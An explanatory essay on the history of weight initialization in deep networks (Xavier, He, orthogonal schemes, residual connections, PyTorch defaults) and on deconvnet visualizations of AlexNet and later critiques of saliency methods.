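Kaiming He and colleagues showed that satisfying either the forward or the backward condition is enough. If the weights satisfy the backward condition exactly, each layer multiplies the variance of the forward signal by the layer's fan-in divided by its fan-out. The fan-out of one layer corresponds to the fan-in of the next, so when these ratios are multiplied together, everything cancels except the ratio between the first width and the last.

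In a convolutional network, the relevant width is the number of feature maps. A unit's fan-in is the area of its filter times the number of input maps, so a 3-by-3 filter over 64 maps has a fan-in of 576. If a network begins with 64 maps and ends with 512, weights that satisfy the backward condition reduce the forward variance by a factor of 8 in total, and the standard deviation by a factor of less than 3. This reduction is harmless because it depends on the first and last widths and does not grow with depth.

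The cancellation also works in linear networks, which means that the compromise in Xavier initialization was unnecessary and can even do harm. In a linear network whose layers alternate between 1,000 and 250 units, for example, the compromise gives every weight a variance of 1/625. Going from 1,000 units to 250 multiplies the forward variance by 1.6, and going back to 1,000 multiplies it by 0.4, so each pair of layers reduces the variance to 64% of its previous value. After twenty layers about 1% is left, and the variance of the gradient shrinks by the same factor. With the forward condition alone, the forward variance would stay constant, and the gradient would return to its original size after every pair.

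Glorot and Bengio's reported experiments could not have shown this because all their hidden layers had the same width. They added that the gains were the same when layers widened or narrowed steadily, a case in which the compromise does little harm.

### What the wrong scale costs in deep ReLU networks

With layers of equal width, Xavier weights have half the variance that a ReLU network needs. Each layer therefore multiplies the standard deviation of the signal by 1/√2, and L layers multiply it by 2^(−L/2). This factor is about 1/2,000 for 22 layers and 1/33,000 for 30. Kaiming He and colleagues trained networks of both depths, and only the deeper one stalled with Xavier weights. The formula gives the size of the signal, but researchers still have to train networks to find the size at which learning stalls.

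They also applied their formula to the older practice of drawing initial weights from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. AlexNet's designers had done this, and many others copied them. The VGG team, which built very deep image classifiers in 2014, reported that networks with more than eight convolutional layers had trouble converging when initialized this way. The team worked around this by training a shallower network first and using its weights to initialize the deeper ones.

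He and colleagues took one of the VGG networks, with ten convolutional layers of 3-by-3 filters. The backward condition gives a standard deviation of √(2/(9 × number of filters)) for each layer:

| Convolutional layers | Filters per layer | Derived standard deviation | Derived value divided by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.059 | 5.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 128 | 0.042 | 4.2 |
| 5 and 6 | 256 | 0.029 | 2.9 |
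| 7 to 10 | 512 | 0.021 | 2.1 |

A gradient that travels from the tenth layer back to the second passes through all nine of these layers. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it arrives about 17,000 times smaller than it should be (5.9 × 4.2² × 2.9² × 2.1⁴), although no single layer is off by more than a factor of six. A standard deviation of 0.01 would have been right for units with 20,000 connections, but those in the table have between 576 and 4,608.

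This calculation predicts the gradient at the start of training, and He and colleagues said only that it may explain the vanishing gradients seen in experiments. They also did not follow their rule in every layer. Their pixel values ran from about −128 to 128, and a network that preserves signals of that size can give the softmax inputs that are too large for it to handle. They therefore used a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first two fully connected layers, where the rule would give about 0.022 for 4,096 inputs, and 0.001 in the last.

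### What inspection contributed to He initialization

He and colleagues did not need to look inside a network to derive their rule. They knew from the VGG team's report and their own attempts that very deep networks were failing to converge. One of the assumptions in the 2010 calculation was plainly false for ReLU, and correcting it took a few lines.

When the 30-layer network stalled with Xavier weights, Kaiming He and colleagues checked their diagnosis by monitoring its gradients, and found that these were vanishing, as the theory predicts. The check was worthwhile because a network can stall for other reasons. It required some care because training included weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Weight decay adds its own term to the gradient, and that term does not vanish, so the total can look normal even when the part that comes from the loss has almost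 disappeared. They suggested checking whether weight decay is the only thing still changing the gradient.

Other people were arriving at the same factor. About eight weeks before *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* appeared, Dieleman wrote in the discussion that Chintala started that increasing the standard deviation of ReLU weights by a factor of √2 helped very deep networks start training. He explained that about half of the units are inactive at first, which halves the variance. The next day, Andrew Saxe, a theorist who had studied learning in deep linear networks, recommended the same √2 for ReLU in code he posted.

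Sussillo (2014), in *Random Walks*, found the right scale by simulation, using only measurements of untrained networks. He built 400 random networks with 100 layers of 100 units, sent random vectors forwards and random gradients backwards, and varied a multiplier on weights whose variance was 1/fan-in. In ReLU networks, signals kept their size when the multiplier was near 1.42, which is close to √2 (about 1.414). Sussillo did not yet have a formula for the nonlinear case but wrote that one might exist, and a later version of the paper derived it.

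So many people reached √2 within a few months that somebody would almost certainly have published it without He and colleagues. This is weaker evidence that Xavier initialization would have been found anyway, because Dieleman, Saxe and Sussillo all knew the 2010 study and built on its way of posing the problem. The advice of 1998 is better evidence for that.

### What the variance leaves out

A signal can keep its variance while losing most of its content, because variance is an average. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, examined products of many random weight matrices, each scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector. Such a product also preserves length on average, but it stretches a few directions enormously and shrinks nearly all the others towards zero. Gradients along the shrunken directions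 vanish before they reach the lower layers.

To fix this, they started each layer with a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so no direction shrinks at any depth. In linear networks trained on MNIST, the number of training steps needed kept rising with depth under the scaled random weights but became independent of depth under the orthogonal ones. The difference was modest at around six layers, a typical depth in large applications at the time.

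A nonlinear network with orthogonal weights still needs the right multiplier, so the scaling rules still matter. In the 2014 discussion, Saxe said that in many cases the multiplier seemed to matter more than orthogonality. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) describes the results of switching nonlinear networks to orthogonal weights as mixed.

Chance also makes individual networks differ from the average. Sussillo showed that the logarithm of a vector's length follows a random walk through the layers of a linear network. Its variance is depth/(2 × width), so wider layers reduce the variation. The length typically varies by about 5% after five layers of 1,000 units, but after 500 layers of 100 units it can easily be five times too large or too small.

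Sussillo also used the measurement to set the multiplier, a method he called random walk initialization. The experimenter passes a batch of real inputs forward through the untrained network, propagates the errors back, and adjusts the multiplier until the gradient is about as large in the first layer as in the last. This takes little computing time and doesn't rely on the assumption that the units are linear or that half of them are inactive.

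### Once training begins

These calculations describe a network before its first update. After that, the weights are no longer independent of the activations, so the variances no longer multiply. For ReLU networks, the factor of one half also becomes unreliable, because it depends on zero biases and weights distributed symmetrically around zero, and training changes both.

Sussillo described one way training can fail even when the initial weights are scaled well. If the biases learn quickly, they can match the average of the desired outputs before the weights have learned anything useful. The scaling is then lost and training stops making progress. Glorot and Bengio had suspected that fast-learning biases started the collapse in their sigmoid networks.

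The equations hold only until the first update, but the work on linear networks partly explains why the initial scale still matters. A network whose weights are all zero sits at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though the loss is not at its minimum. Small weights start a network close to that point. In the 2014 discussion, Saxe explained that the time a deep linear network spends there is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the product of the strengths of all its layers. If every layer is slightly too weak, ε shrinks exponentially with depth, so this time grows exponentially. If the same holds roughly for ReLU networks, one with 30 layers and Xavier weights would spend about sixteen times as long near the saddle point as one with 22, which fits a gradual slowdown better than a sharp limit on depth.

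Saxe and colleagues also found that, in linear networks with the starting weights they analysed, the difference between the squared strengths of any two layers stays at its initial value throughout training, so layers that start equally strong remain so. They did not expect their solutions to remain accurate once a network's units leave the linear range of their activation functions.

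## What training runs showed about the new initializations

A variance calculation can predict that signals will pass through an untrained network without dying out, but not that the network will be more accurate after training. Testing that requires training runs that differ only in their starting weights. In the two main sets of runs, Xavier initialization cut the error of tanh networks by over 40% on one task, while He initialization made almost no difference to the accuracy of a ReLU network that could already train without it.

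### Tanh, softsign and sigmoid networks

This table shows test errors for networks with five hidden layers that Glorot and Bengio trained on their four image datasets. The older rule draws weights uniformly between −1/√fan-in and 1/√fan-in.

| Activation function and starting weights | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, older rule | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.90% | 70.58% |
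| Tanh, Xavier | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |
| Softsign, older rule | 16.27% | 1.64% | 55.78% | 69.14% |
| Softsign, Xavier | 16.06% | 1.72% | 53.80% | 68.13% |
| Sigmoid, older rule | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |

Tanh networks improved on every dataset, but only the Shapeset gain was dramatic. The MNIST gain was 12 images out of 10,000, which could easily be luck. The gains of 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on Small-ImageNet are too large to come from the choice of test images, though the networks still misclassified more than half of the images on both datasets.

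On Shapeset, switching from tanh to softsign reduced error almost as much as switching to Xavier weights, and doing both was no better than making either change alone. This suggests that the two changes fix the same problem, presumably the heavy saturation that Glorot and Bengio saw on this task. On CIFAR-10, softsign alone gained almost nothing, while Xavier weights helped both activation functions, so the weight scale must have been doing something other than preventing saturation.

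The sigmoid network had learned very little on Shapeset, since guessing among nine equally common answers gives an error of 89%.

Glorot and Bengio also tried to fix the tanh networks without changing the starting weights. They gave each weight its own learning rate, based on an estimate of either the curvature of the loss or the variance of the gradient for that weight. This lowered the error on Shapeset less than Xavier initialization did, and combining the two lowered it the most.

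The low Shapeset errors also depended on an endless supply of images. With only 100,000 images, a five-layer tanh network with Xavier weights had an error of 50.47%. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that is not a neural network, had an error of 59.47% on the same images.

### How much of the pre-training gap was left

Glorot and Bengio concluded that keeping signals the same size from layer to layer removes "a good part of the discrepancy" between plain and pre-trained networks. They plotted a pre-trained network's error on Shapeset during training but did not give a number for its final error.

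Glorot and colleagues published results for other datasets, including NISTP and NORB, a year later in their study of the ReLU. NISTP contains over 80 million distorted images of handwritten characters, and NORB has about 230,000 training images of toys against cluttered backgrounds. The networks had three hidden layers, except on NORB, where they had two.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
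|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, no pre-training | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| Tanh, pre-trained | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
| ReLU, no pre-training | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| ReLU, pre-trained | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |

Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how much "a good part" is. On CIFAR-10, Xavier weights lowered the error of tanh networks from 55.9% to 52.9%, and pre-trained networks reached 50.8%, so the new weights closed a little over half of the gap with pre-training. On MNIST they closed about a fifth of it. These fractions could be well off, because the studies used networks of different depths and divided the CIFAR-10 images differently.

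ReLU networks did not need pre-training on the two larger datasets, but it lowered their error slightly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images each. Glorot and colleagues then varied the share of NORB images that had labels. Pre-training helped ReLU networks a lot when labels were scarce and not at all when every image had one, whereas tanh networks benefited throughout. Pre-training also helped on text when few examples had labels. With 10,000 labelled restaurant reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones, it reduced a ReLU network's typical error in predicting a reviewer's star rating from 0.83 stars to 0.75.

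Saturation plots would have been a poor guide for ReLU networks. A ReLU is flat for negative inputs, and Glorot and colleagues worried that this would block the gradient. So they also tested the softplus, log(1 + e^x), a smooth version of the ReLU whose slope is never zero. Without pre-training, the softplus did worse than the ReLU on all four datasets. On NORB, they sharpened the softplus in steps until it became a ReLU, and the error fell at every step, from 17.68% to 16.40%.

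In the trained ReLU networks, between 68% and 83% of the activations were exactly zero, partly because the training penalized large activations. Anyone who judged these networks by their share of saturated units would have rejected them. Glorot and colleagues suggested that a flat region in the activation function does little harm as long as some units in each layer stay active and pass the gradient on.

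### The VGG networks and their borrowed weights

Three hidden layers are not many, and deeper ReLU networks still had trouble starting to train. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, described VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers. Only the 11-layer network was shallow enough to train from random weights. To train a deeper one, they copied the first four convolutional layers and the three fully connected layers from the trained 11-layer network, and initialized the layers in between randomly.

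After submitting their VGG paper, Simonyan and Zisserman found that Glorot and Bengio's initialization made it unnecessary to pre-train a shallower network first. This is good evidence that the initialization worked outside the laboratory that proposed it, and with ReLUs, which the 2010 derivation did not cover. Simonyan and Zisserman did not report whether the networks trained this way were more accurate.

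The scale of Simonyan and Zisserman's original weights is somewhat unclear. They reported a variance of 0.01, which means a standard deviation of 0.1, but Kaiming He and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 0.01 when they calculated that the gradient in a VGG network would arrive 17,000 times too small. We can check both values against the 11-layer network, which did train. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same calculation makes its gradient about 15,000 times too large by the second convolutional layer, and training would almost certainly have diverged. With 0.01, the gradient is about 700 times too small, and a network can still train under those conditions. The printed variance is probably a mistake, and He and colleagues probably assumed the correct standard deviation.

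GoogLeNet, the 22-layer network that won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest, used a different training aid. Extra classifiers attached to its middle layers gave the lower layers a shorter path to the loss. *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) reports training both GoogLeNet and the 16-layer VGG network without extra classifiers or weights taken from another network. Neither network did well, possibly because the set of labelled images was small, so the experiment shows little more than that both could train without these aids.

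By then, adding layers was already helping less. When Simonyan and Zisserman trained and tested at a single image size, the top-5 error fell from 10.4% with 11 layers to 8.8% with 16, then rose to 9.0% with 19.

### Xavier against He initialization

Kaiming He and colleagues compared their initialization with Xavier's in ReLU networks of three depths, all trained on ImageNet. With 14 layers, the top-5 error was 13.44% with Xavier weights and 13.34% with He weights, a difference of 50 images out of 50,000. They did not claim an advantage in accuracy. With 22 layers, both networks trained, but the one with He weights began to improve earlier.

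Kaiming He and colleagues built the third network, which had 30 layers, by adding sixteen convolutional layers to the 14-layer one. It did not learn at all with Xavier weights, even when they trained it for longer, but it trained normally with He weights. As the derivation predicts, a factor of √2 per layer made no visible difference at 14 layers but a decisive one at 30.

The initialization removed one obstacle to depth, but another remained. The 30-layer network had a top-5 error of 16.59%, over 3 points worse than that of the 14-layer network it extended. Kaiming He and colleagues also added between three and nine layers to their large 22-layer network. The extra layers raised the error on both training and test images in the first 20 epochs, so the researchers stopped adding layers and made the network wider instead.

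### What produced the 4.94% result

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* is best known for a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, below the 5.1% that a trained human annotator had scored. The 2014 contest winner had 6.66%. He and colleagues reported enough intermediate results to take the figure apart, starting from the best published result for VGG-19, the 19-layer VGG network:

| Network | Top-5 error | Change in points |
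|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 7.1% | |
| He and colleagues' 19-layer network, with ReLU | 6.51% | −0.59 |
| The same network with PReLU | 6.28% | −0.23 |
| Three more layers | 6.27% | −0.01 |
| More filters in each layer | 5.71% | −0.56 |
| Six networks combined | 4.94% | −0.77 |

(The last figure is for the contest's test images and the others are for validation images, so the final step is not an exact comparison.)

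Parametric ReLU (PReLU), a unit that learns its own slope for negative inputs, lowered the 14-layer network's top-5 error from 13.34% to 12.75%. Almost all of that gain remained when the units of each layer shared a single slope, which added only 13 parameters to the network, so the gain did not come from extra capacity. The gain from PReLU was also larger than the difference between the two initializations in the same network.

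Widening the network and combining several networks produced more than half of the total reduction, and neither involves initialization. Initialization could have contributed only to the step from VGG-19 to the first of the new networks. He and colleagues credited that step mainly to training all the layers together from the start, without weights borrowed from a shallower network. But they also varied the size of the training images throughout training, which the VGG team did only in a later stage, and they pooled the last feature maps at several scales. The architecture probably did not cause the improvement, because in earlier tests their network did about as well as a VGG-19 that they retrained with He initialization and the same pooling.

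Even if all 0.59 points came from training the layers together, Xavier initialization would have made that training possible. The networks behind the 4.94% result had at most 22 layers, and He and colleagues stated that Xavier initialization does not stall networks of that size. Well-scaled random weights may have contributed up to a quarter of the improvement over VGG-19, but the correction for ReLU probably contributed very little.

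The comparison with people is also weaker than the headline suggests. The human error rate of 5.1% comes from 1,500 images, so its standard error is about 0.6 points, several times the gap between it and the network's 4.94%. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that the result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general.

### Why deeper networks got worse

Later that year, the same four researchers trained plain networks with 18 and 34 layers for *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Both networks used He initialization and batch normalization, which rescales each layer's signals throughout training. The top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, rose from 27.94% with 18 layers to 28.54% with 34. The deeper network also had a higher training error, so it was not overfitting.

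This is strange, because a 34-layer network can represent anything that an 18-layer one can. Eighteen of its layers could be copies of the smaller network's layers, and the other 16 could pass their input on unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find even that solution.

He and colleagues checked for vanishing gradients and found that the back-propagated gradients had healthy sizes. Training for three times as long did not fix the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but left the cause open. One possible cause is the distortion that Saxe and colleagues had described in linear networks, which a check of overall gradient size would miss because the gradient keeps its average size while shrinking in most directions.

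So inspection ruled out the leading explanation without suggesting a remedy. The remedy came from the thought experiment about copied layers. If a layer should sometimes pass its input on unchanged, the designer can make that easy by adding the input back to the output:

output = F(x) + x.

Here x is the input to a block of two or three layers, and F(x) is what those layers compute from it. To pass x through unchanged, gradient descent only has to push the weights in F towards zero, whereas in a plain network it has to build an exact copy of x out of nonlinear units. The added connection is called a residual connection, and in its basic form it has no weights.

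With residual connections, the 34-layer network's top-1 error fell from 28.54% to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's hardly changed. A single 152-layer version reached a top-5 error of 4.49%, and a combination of six residual networks won the 2015 contest with 3.57%. A 34-layer residual network matched the best single PReLU network's 5.71% with about a fifteenth of the computation.

After designing residual networks, Kaiming He and colleagues looked inside the networks again. On CIFAR-10, the layers of residual networks had smaller outputs than those of plain networks, and deeper residual networks had smaller outputs still. This fits their idea that each block makes only a slight correction to its input.

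Residual connections also made it possible to train very deep networks. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 110 layers had an error of over 60%, compared with 6.43% for the best residual network of that depth. A residual network with 1,202 layers fitted its training images almost perfectly but had an error of 7.93% on new images, worse than the 110-layer residual network. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting.

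The fix is not complete in every setting. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) describes tests on simplified networks, with ten random starts for each type. Increasing the depth from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.5 times worse in plain networks and 1.5 times worse in residual ones. The 44-layer plain network trained only with a learning rate ten times smaller than the others used, which may explain part of its disadvantage after the same number of epochs.

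### What software libraries use today

PyTorch's documentation still lists the older rule as the default for its *Linear* layer.

This is hard to see in the code, which calls a function named after Kaiming He. PyTorch's developers set the slope for negative inputs in He and colleagues' general formula to √5, which gives the same variance as the older rule. Hardly anybody uses units with such a slope. A comment in the source code confirms that this setting and the older rule are the same.

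Users have repeatedly asked why PyTorch uses this default. In the forum thread *nn.Linear default weight initialisation assumes leaky relu activation*, one person answered that the code follows the 1998 advice of Le Cun and colleagues, but this repeats the confusion between standard deviation and limit that Dieleman noticed in 2014. According to a more convincing reply in another PyTorch forum thread, about where the √5 comes from, the developers rewrote their original rule using the newer function, and users should not take it as a recommendation.

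PyTorch's default weight variance is six times too small for ReLU layers, so ten plain layers shrink the signal to about 1/7,800 of its size. With Xavier weights, He and colleagues' 22-layer network shrank the signal less than that and trained, while their 30-layer network shrank it more and stalled. If the same limits apply, a plain ReLU network with PyTorch's default weights should start to have trouble training at around ten layers. Keras, another popular library, uses Xavier initialization for its standard layers, as a user's question in *Dense Layer Initialization does not seems Glorot Uniform* illustrates.

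People who build deep networks often replace the default initialization. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, its standard implementation of residual networks, applies He initialization to every convolutional layer. Only the final linear layer keeps the older default, and a scaling error in a single layer cannot compound. An optional setting, off by default, makes the residual part of every block output zero at the start of training, so that each block passes on only what its shortcut carries. This abandons the aim of preserving variance inside the block, but according to a comment in the code, it improves the model by 0.2% to 0.3%.

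The choice between the older rule, Xavier and He should matter much less in networks with both normalization and residual connections. If every weight in a layer is ten times too large, the normalization that follows divides out that factor, so the scale affects only how large each update is relative to the weights. The residual connections also carry signals and gradients past the layers, so small errors need not multiply through the whole depth. However, He and colleagues used the same initialization in all their plain and residual networks, so their results do not test this expectation. PyTorch has kept its default initialization, but this is only indirect evidence, because the library's own residual networks do not rely on that default where depth could make it harmful.

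## How Zeiler and Fergus visualized AlexNet and changed it

AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its first layer used 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels with a stride of 4. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus visualized the first two layers, found faults in both, and changed the first layer's filter size and stride.

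Each first-layer filter is a grid of weights for the red, green and blue values of an image patch, so it can be displayed as a small colour picture. A second-layer filter has weights for dozens of feature maps instead of three colours, so it can't be displayed directly. For the higher layers, Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet, which runs a trained network backwards from one activation to the pixels. Zeiler had earlier worked on deconvnets for learning from unlabelled images, but here the deconvnet is not trained and takes all its weights from the network being examined.

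### From one activation back to the pixels

The procedure starts with a forward pass on a photograph. The experimenter then picks one activation, sets every other activation in that layer to zero, and sends the result back down through the layers. Each step down applies up to three operations: unpooling, rectifying and filtering.

Max-pooling keeps the largest activation in each block and discards the others, so nobody can undo it exactly. But the experimenter can record where each maximum was during the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus called these records switches. In the following example, pooling works on blocks of 2 by 2:

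| Row | Feature map on the way up | Map after unpooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 4, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 3 |
| 4 | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

On the way up, pooling keeps 5 and 2 from the upper two blocks and 2 and 6 from the lower two. Suppose that the layers above send back 4 and 0 for the upper blocks and 1 and 3 for the lower ones. Each value goes to the position where its block had its maximum, and all other positions get zero. (AlexNet's pooling blocks are 3 by 3 and overlap, so one position can be the maximum of several blocks. The values sent back to it then add up.)

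Rectifying sets negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a ReLU's outputs are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be negative either.

The last operation reverses the filters. In the forward pass, a filter turns a patch into one number. The deconvnet takes one number and writes a copy of the filter, multiplied by that number, onto the patch. If the weights are 1, −2 and 1 and the number is 3, it writes 3, −6 and 3. Where copies from neighbouring positions overlap, the deconvnet adds them. In matrix terms, it multiplies by the transpose of the forward weights.

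The last step produces a picture that resembles a small piece of the photograph, with some structures emphasized and others missing.

A deconvnet's computation is very nearly backpropagation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explained how deconvnets relate to pictures made from the gradient, which show how much an activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. Unpooling with switches and filtering with transposed weights are exactly what backpropagation does. The main difference is at the ReLU, where backpropagation lets a signal through if the unit was active on the forward pass, while a deconvnet lets it through if the signal itself is positive. This difference makes the pictures much clearer, but they are no longer derivatives, and it is harder to say exactly what they measure.

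### What the nine strongest activations showed

Zeiler and Fergus took a random selection of feature maps from their finished, redesigned network and searched the ImageNet validation images for each map's nine strongest activations. They projected each activation down to pixels separately and printed the projections beside the original image patches. They used nine activations to avoid relying on one image per unit, which Erhan and colleagues had warned against.

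The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours. The third responded to printed text and to textures such as mesh patterns. Maps in the fourth layer were more specific to particular classes; one responded to dog faces and another to birds' legs. In the fifth layer, the nine pictures for a map often showed whole objects, such as keyboards or dogs, in quite different poses.

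The projections sometimes suggested what a feature map responded to when the patches did not. The nine patches for one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common, but their projections emphasized the grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the strongest activation of selected feature maps during training. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper ones took 40 to 50 epochs to develop, so the two concluded that networks should be trained until they fully converge. In a separate test on five images, small shifts and changes of scale altered the first layer's activations drastically and the top layer's much less.

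### Filters that were too strong

The pictures led to changes in three places, and only one of them required a deconvnet:

| What Zeiler and Fergus saw | How they saw it | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| A few first-layer filters dominated the rest | Printing the filters during training | A cap on filter strength |
| AlexNet's first-layer filters had very high and very low frequencies, with little between | Printing the filters | Smaller filters, smaller stride |
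| AlexNet's second layer showed aliasing | Deconvnet | Smaller stride |

The cap limits the root mean square of each filter's weights to 0.1. When a filter exceeds that limit, the training program scales it back to 0.1, so a filter at 0.25 has all its weights multiplied by 0.4. Zeiler and Fergus called this crucial, especially in the first layer. That makes sense, because raw pixel values are larger than most hidden activations and so produce larger weight gradients. But they gave no error rate for a network trained without the cap, so the only evidence that it helps is their statement and one picture of badly unbalanced filters.

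A filter's frequency is how quickly its weights alternate across its grid. A low-frequency filter detects broad changes in brightness or colour, and a high-frequency one detects stripes a pixel or two wide. AlexNet had many filters of both kinds but few for stripes of intermediate width.

### Why a stride of 4 confuses fine patterns

Aliasing happens when samples of a pattern are too sparse and so look like a different, coarser pattern. The same effect can make a wheel in a film appear to turn slowly backwards.

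Take an image of soft vertical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, with brightness running from 1 to −1, and another whose stripes repeat every 20 pixels. The table shows the first six readings from each image with a stride of 4 and with a stride of 2:

| Stripes repeat every | Stride | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 4 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1.00 |
| 20 pixels | 4 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1.00 |
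| 5 pixels | 2 | 1.00, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, 1.00 |
| 20 pixels | 2 | 1.00, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81, −1.00 |

The fine and broad stripes give identical readings with a stride of 4 but are easy to tell apart with a stride of 2. In general, to be distinguishable from a broader pattern, a pattern has to repeat at most once every two readings, which means at most once every 8 pixels with a stride of 4 and once every 4 pixels with a stride of 2.

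A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum over a patch of pixels, which can prevent aliasing. A filter that averages over its whole patch cancels out fine stripes before the stride samples its output. But the output of a filter tuned to fine stripes rises and falls with them, and the stride then samples that output too sparsely. AlexNet was especially prone to aliasing because it combined many high-frequency filters with a stride of 4.

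Zeiler and Fergus made deconvnet pictures of AlexNet's second layer and found artifacts, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4. They reduced that stride to 2 and shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The artifacts were gone from the new pictures. The first-layer filters were also more distinct from one another, and fewer were "dead", meaning that they had learned no visible pattern.

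Zeiler and Fergus claimed that the new layers retain much more information, and the number of activations supports this. An image supplies 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. After the first pooling step, AlexNet has 27 × 27 × 96 activations, or about 70,000, while the redesigned network has 55 × 55 × 96, or about 290,000. The redesigned first layer needs about 1.6 times as many multiplications, because each filter is smaller but is applied at four times as many positions.

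Zeiler and Fergus also increased the stride of the second layer from 1 to 2, which brought the later feature maps back to AlexNet's size. They mentioned this change when they reported their results, but not among the remedies for the problems they had seen. They also connected layers 3 to 5 fully, whereas Krizhevsky and colleagues had left out some of those connections because they split their network across two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network, now called ZFNet, on one card in about 12 days, and it made fewer errors than AlexNet.

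Zeiler and Fergus reported that the pictures led them to change the first two layers, but they did not say which problem the smaller filters were meant to solve. A 7-pixel filter cannot hold a very broad wave, so the smaller size may have shifted the filters towards intermediate frequencies. They changed the filter size and the stride together, so the before-and-after pictures do not show which change had which effect.

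### Whether the pictures show what a network learned

Zeiler and Fergus believed their projections showed which parts of an image help the network tell classes apart. Later researchers found good reasons to doubt this.

The deconvnet first ran into difficulty in a network without pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) replaced every pooling layer with a convolution of stride 2, which left no switches to record. The deconvnet still gave clear patterns for the first three layers, even without a photograph, but it didn't give recognizable pictures for higher layers. They explained that a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so there is no single picture to recover without a particular photograph.

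Their remedy was guided backpropagation, which lets a signal through a ReLU only if both the forward input and the signal from above are positive. The three methods treat a ReLU as follows:

| Forward input | Signal from above | Backpropagation passes on | Deconvnet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
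| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation gave sharper pictures than the deconvnet, with or without switches. But a sharper picture is not necessarily a more faithful one.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested the deconvnet on AlexNet. They ran a photograph forward and kept its switches, which record where things were in the photograph. They then projected back from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random mixture of all units. If the resulting picture describes the unit, it should change when the unit does, but it hardly changed, particularly at the top of the network. Most of what the viewer sees therefore comes from the switches. They concluded that these pictures are poor descriptions of individual units, especially deep ones.

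(Their deconvnet pictures were also less sharp than those published in 2013. They suspected that the modified AlexNet was responsible, but could not get a copy to check.)

This objection affects a display of the nine strongest activations less than it might seem. Searching thousands of photographs for those activations reveals a lot about a feature map without relying on the deconvnet. If all nine patches contain dog faces, the map probably responds to dog faces. The grass example is more doubtful because that conclusion came from the projections alone.

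Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained how an untrained network can still produce a good picture of its input. For example, a patch of two pixels might have the values 1 and 0, and four filters the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two filters are active, because only they give a positive sum. Adding their weights gives (2, 0), which is the original patch at twice the strength. With many random filters, the same thing happens for patches of any size, because the active filters all partly match the patch and their differences from it average out. The signals passed down from the layer above must be positive, which the rectifying step ensures, because signals of mixed sign would cancel the patch as well.

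A deconvnet ignores whether a unit was active, so it depends on max-pooling. The maximum in a pooling block is nearly always at a position where the filter matched the image, and the switches record that position. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in a small network with random weights, where the deconvnet produced noise without pooling and a recognizable cat with it.

Training does change the pictures. When the 16-layer VGG network had random weights, the deconvnet reproduced the photograph in fine detail, whereas after training it reproduced only some patches, such as those with edges. Nie and colleagues called this partial image recovery, but it had little to do with the network's answer. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", the deconvnet picture stayed almost the same, while the ordinary gradient changed a great deal.

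In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised a general way to test this doubt. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer and working down, and checked whether pictures meant to explain the network's decisions changed. Pictures from guided backpropagation did not change, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no neural network. Adebayo and colleagues warned that people tend to accept such a picture because it highlights the object they expect.

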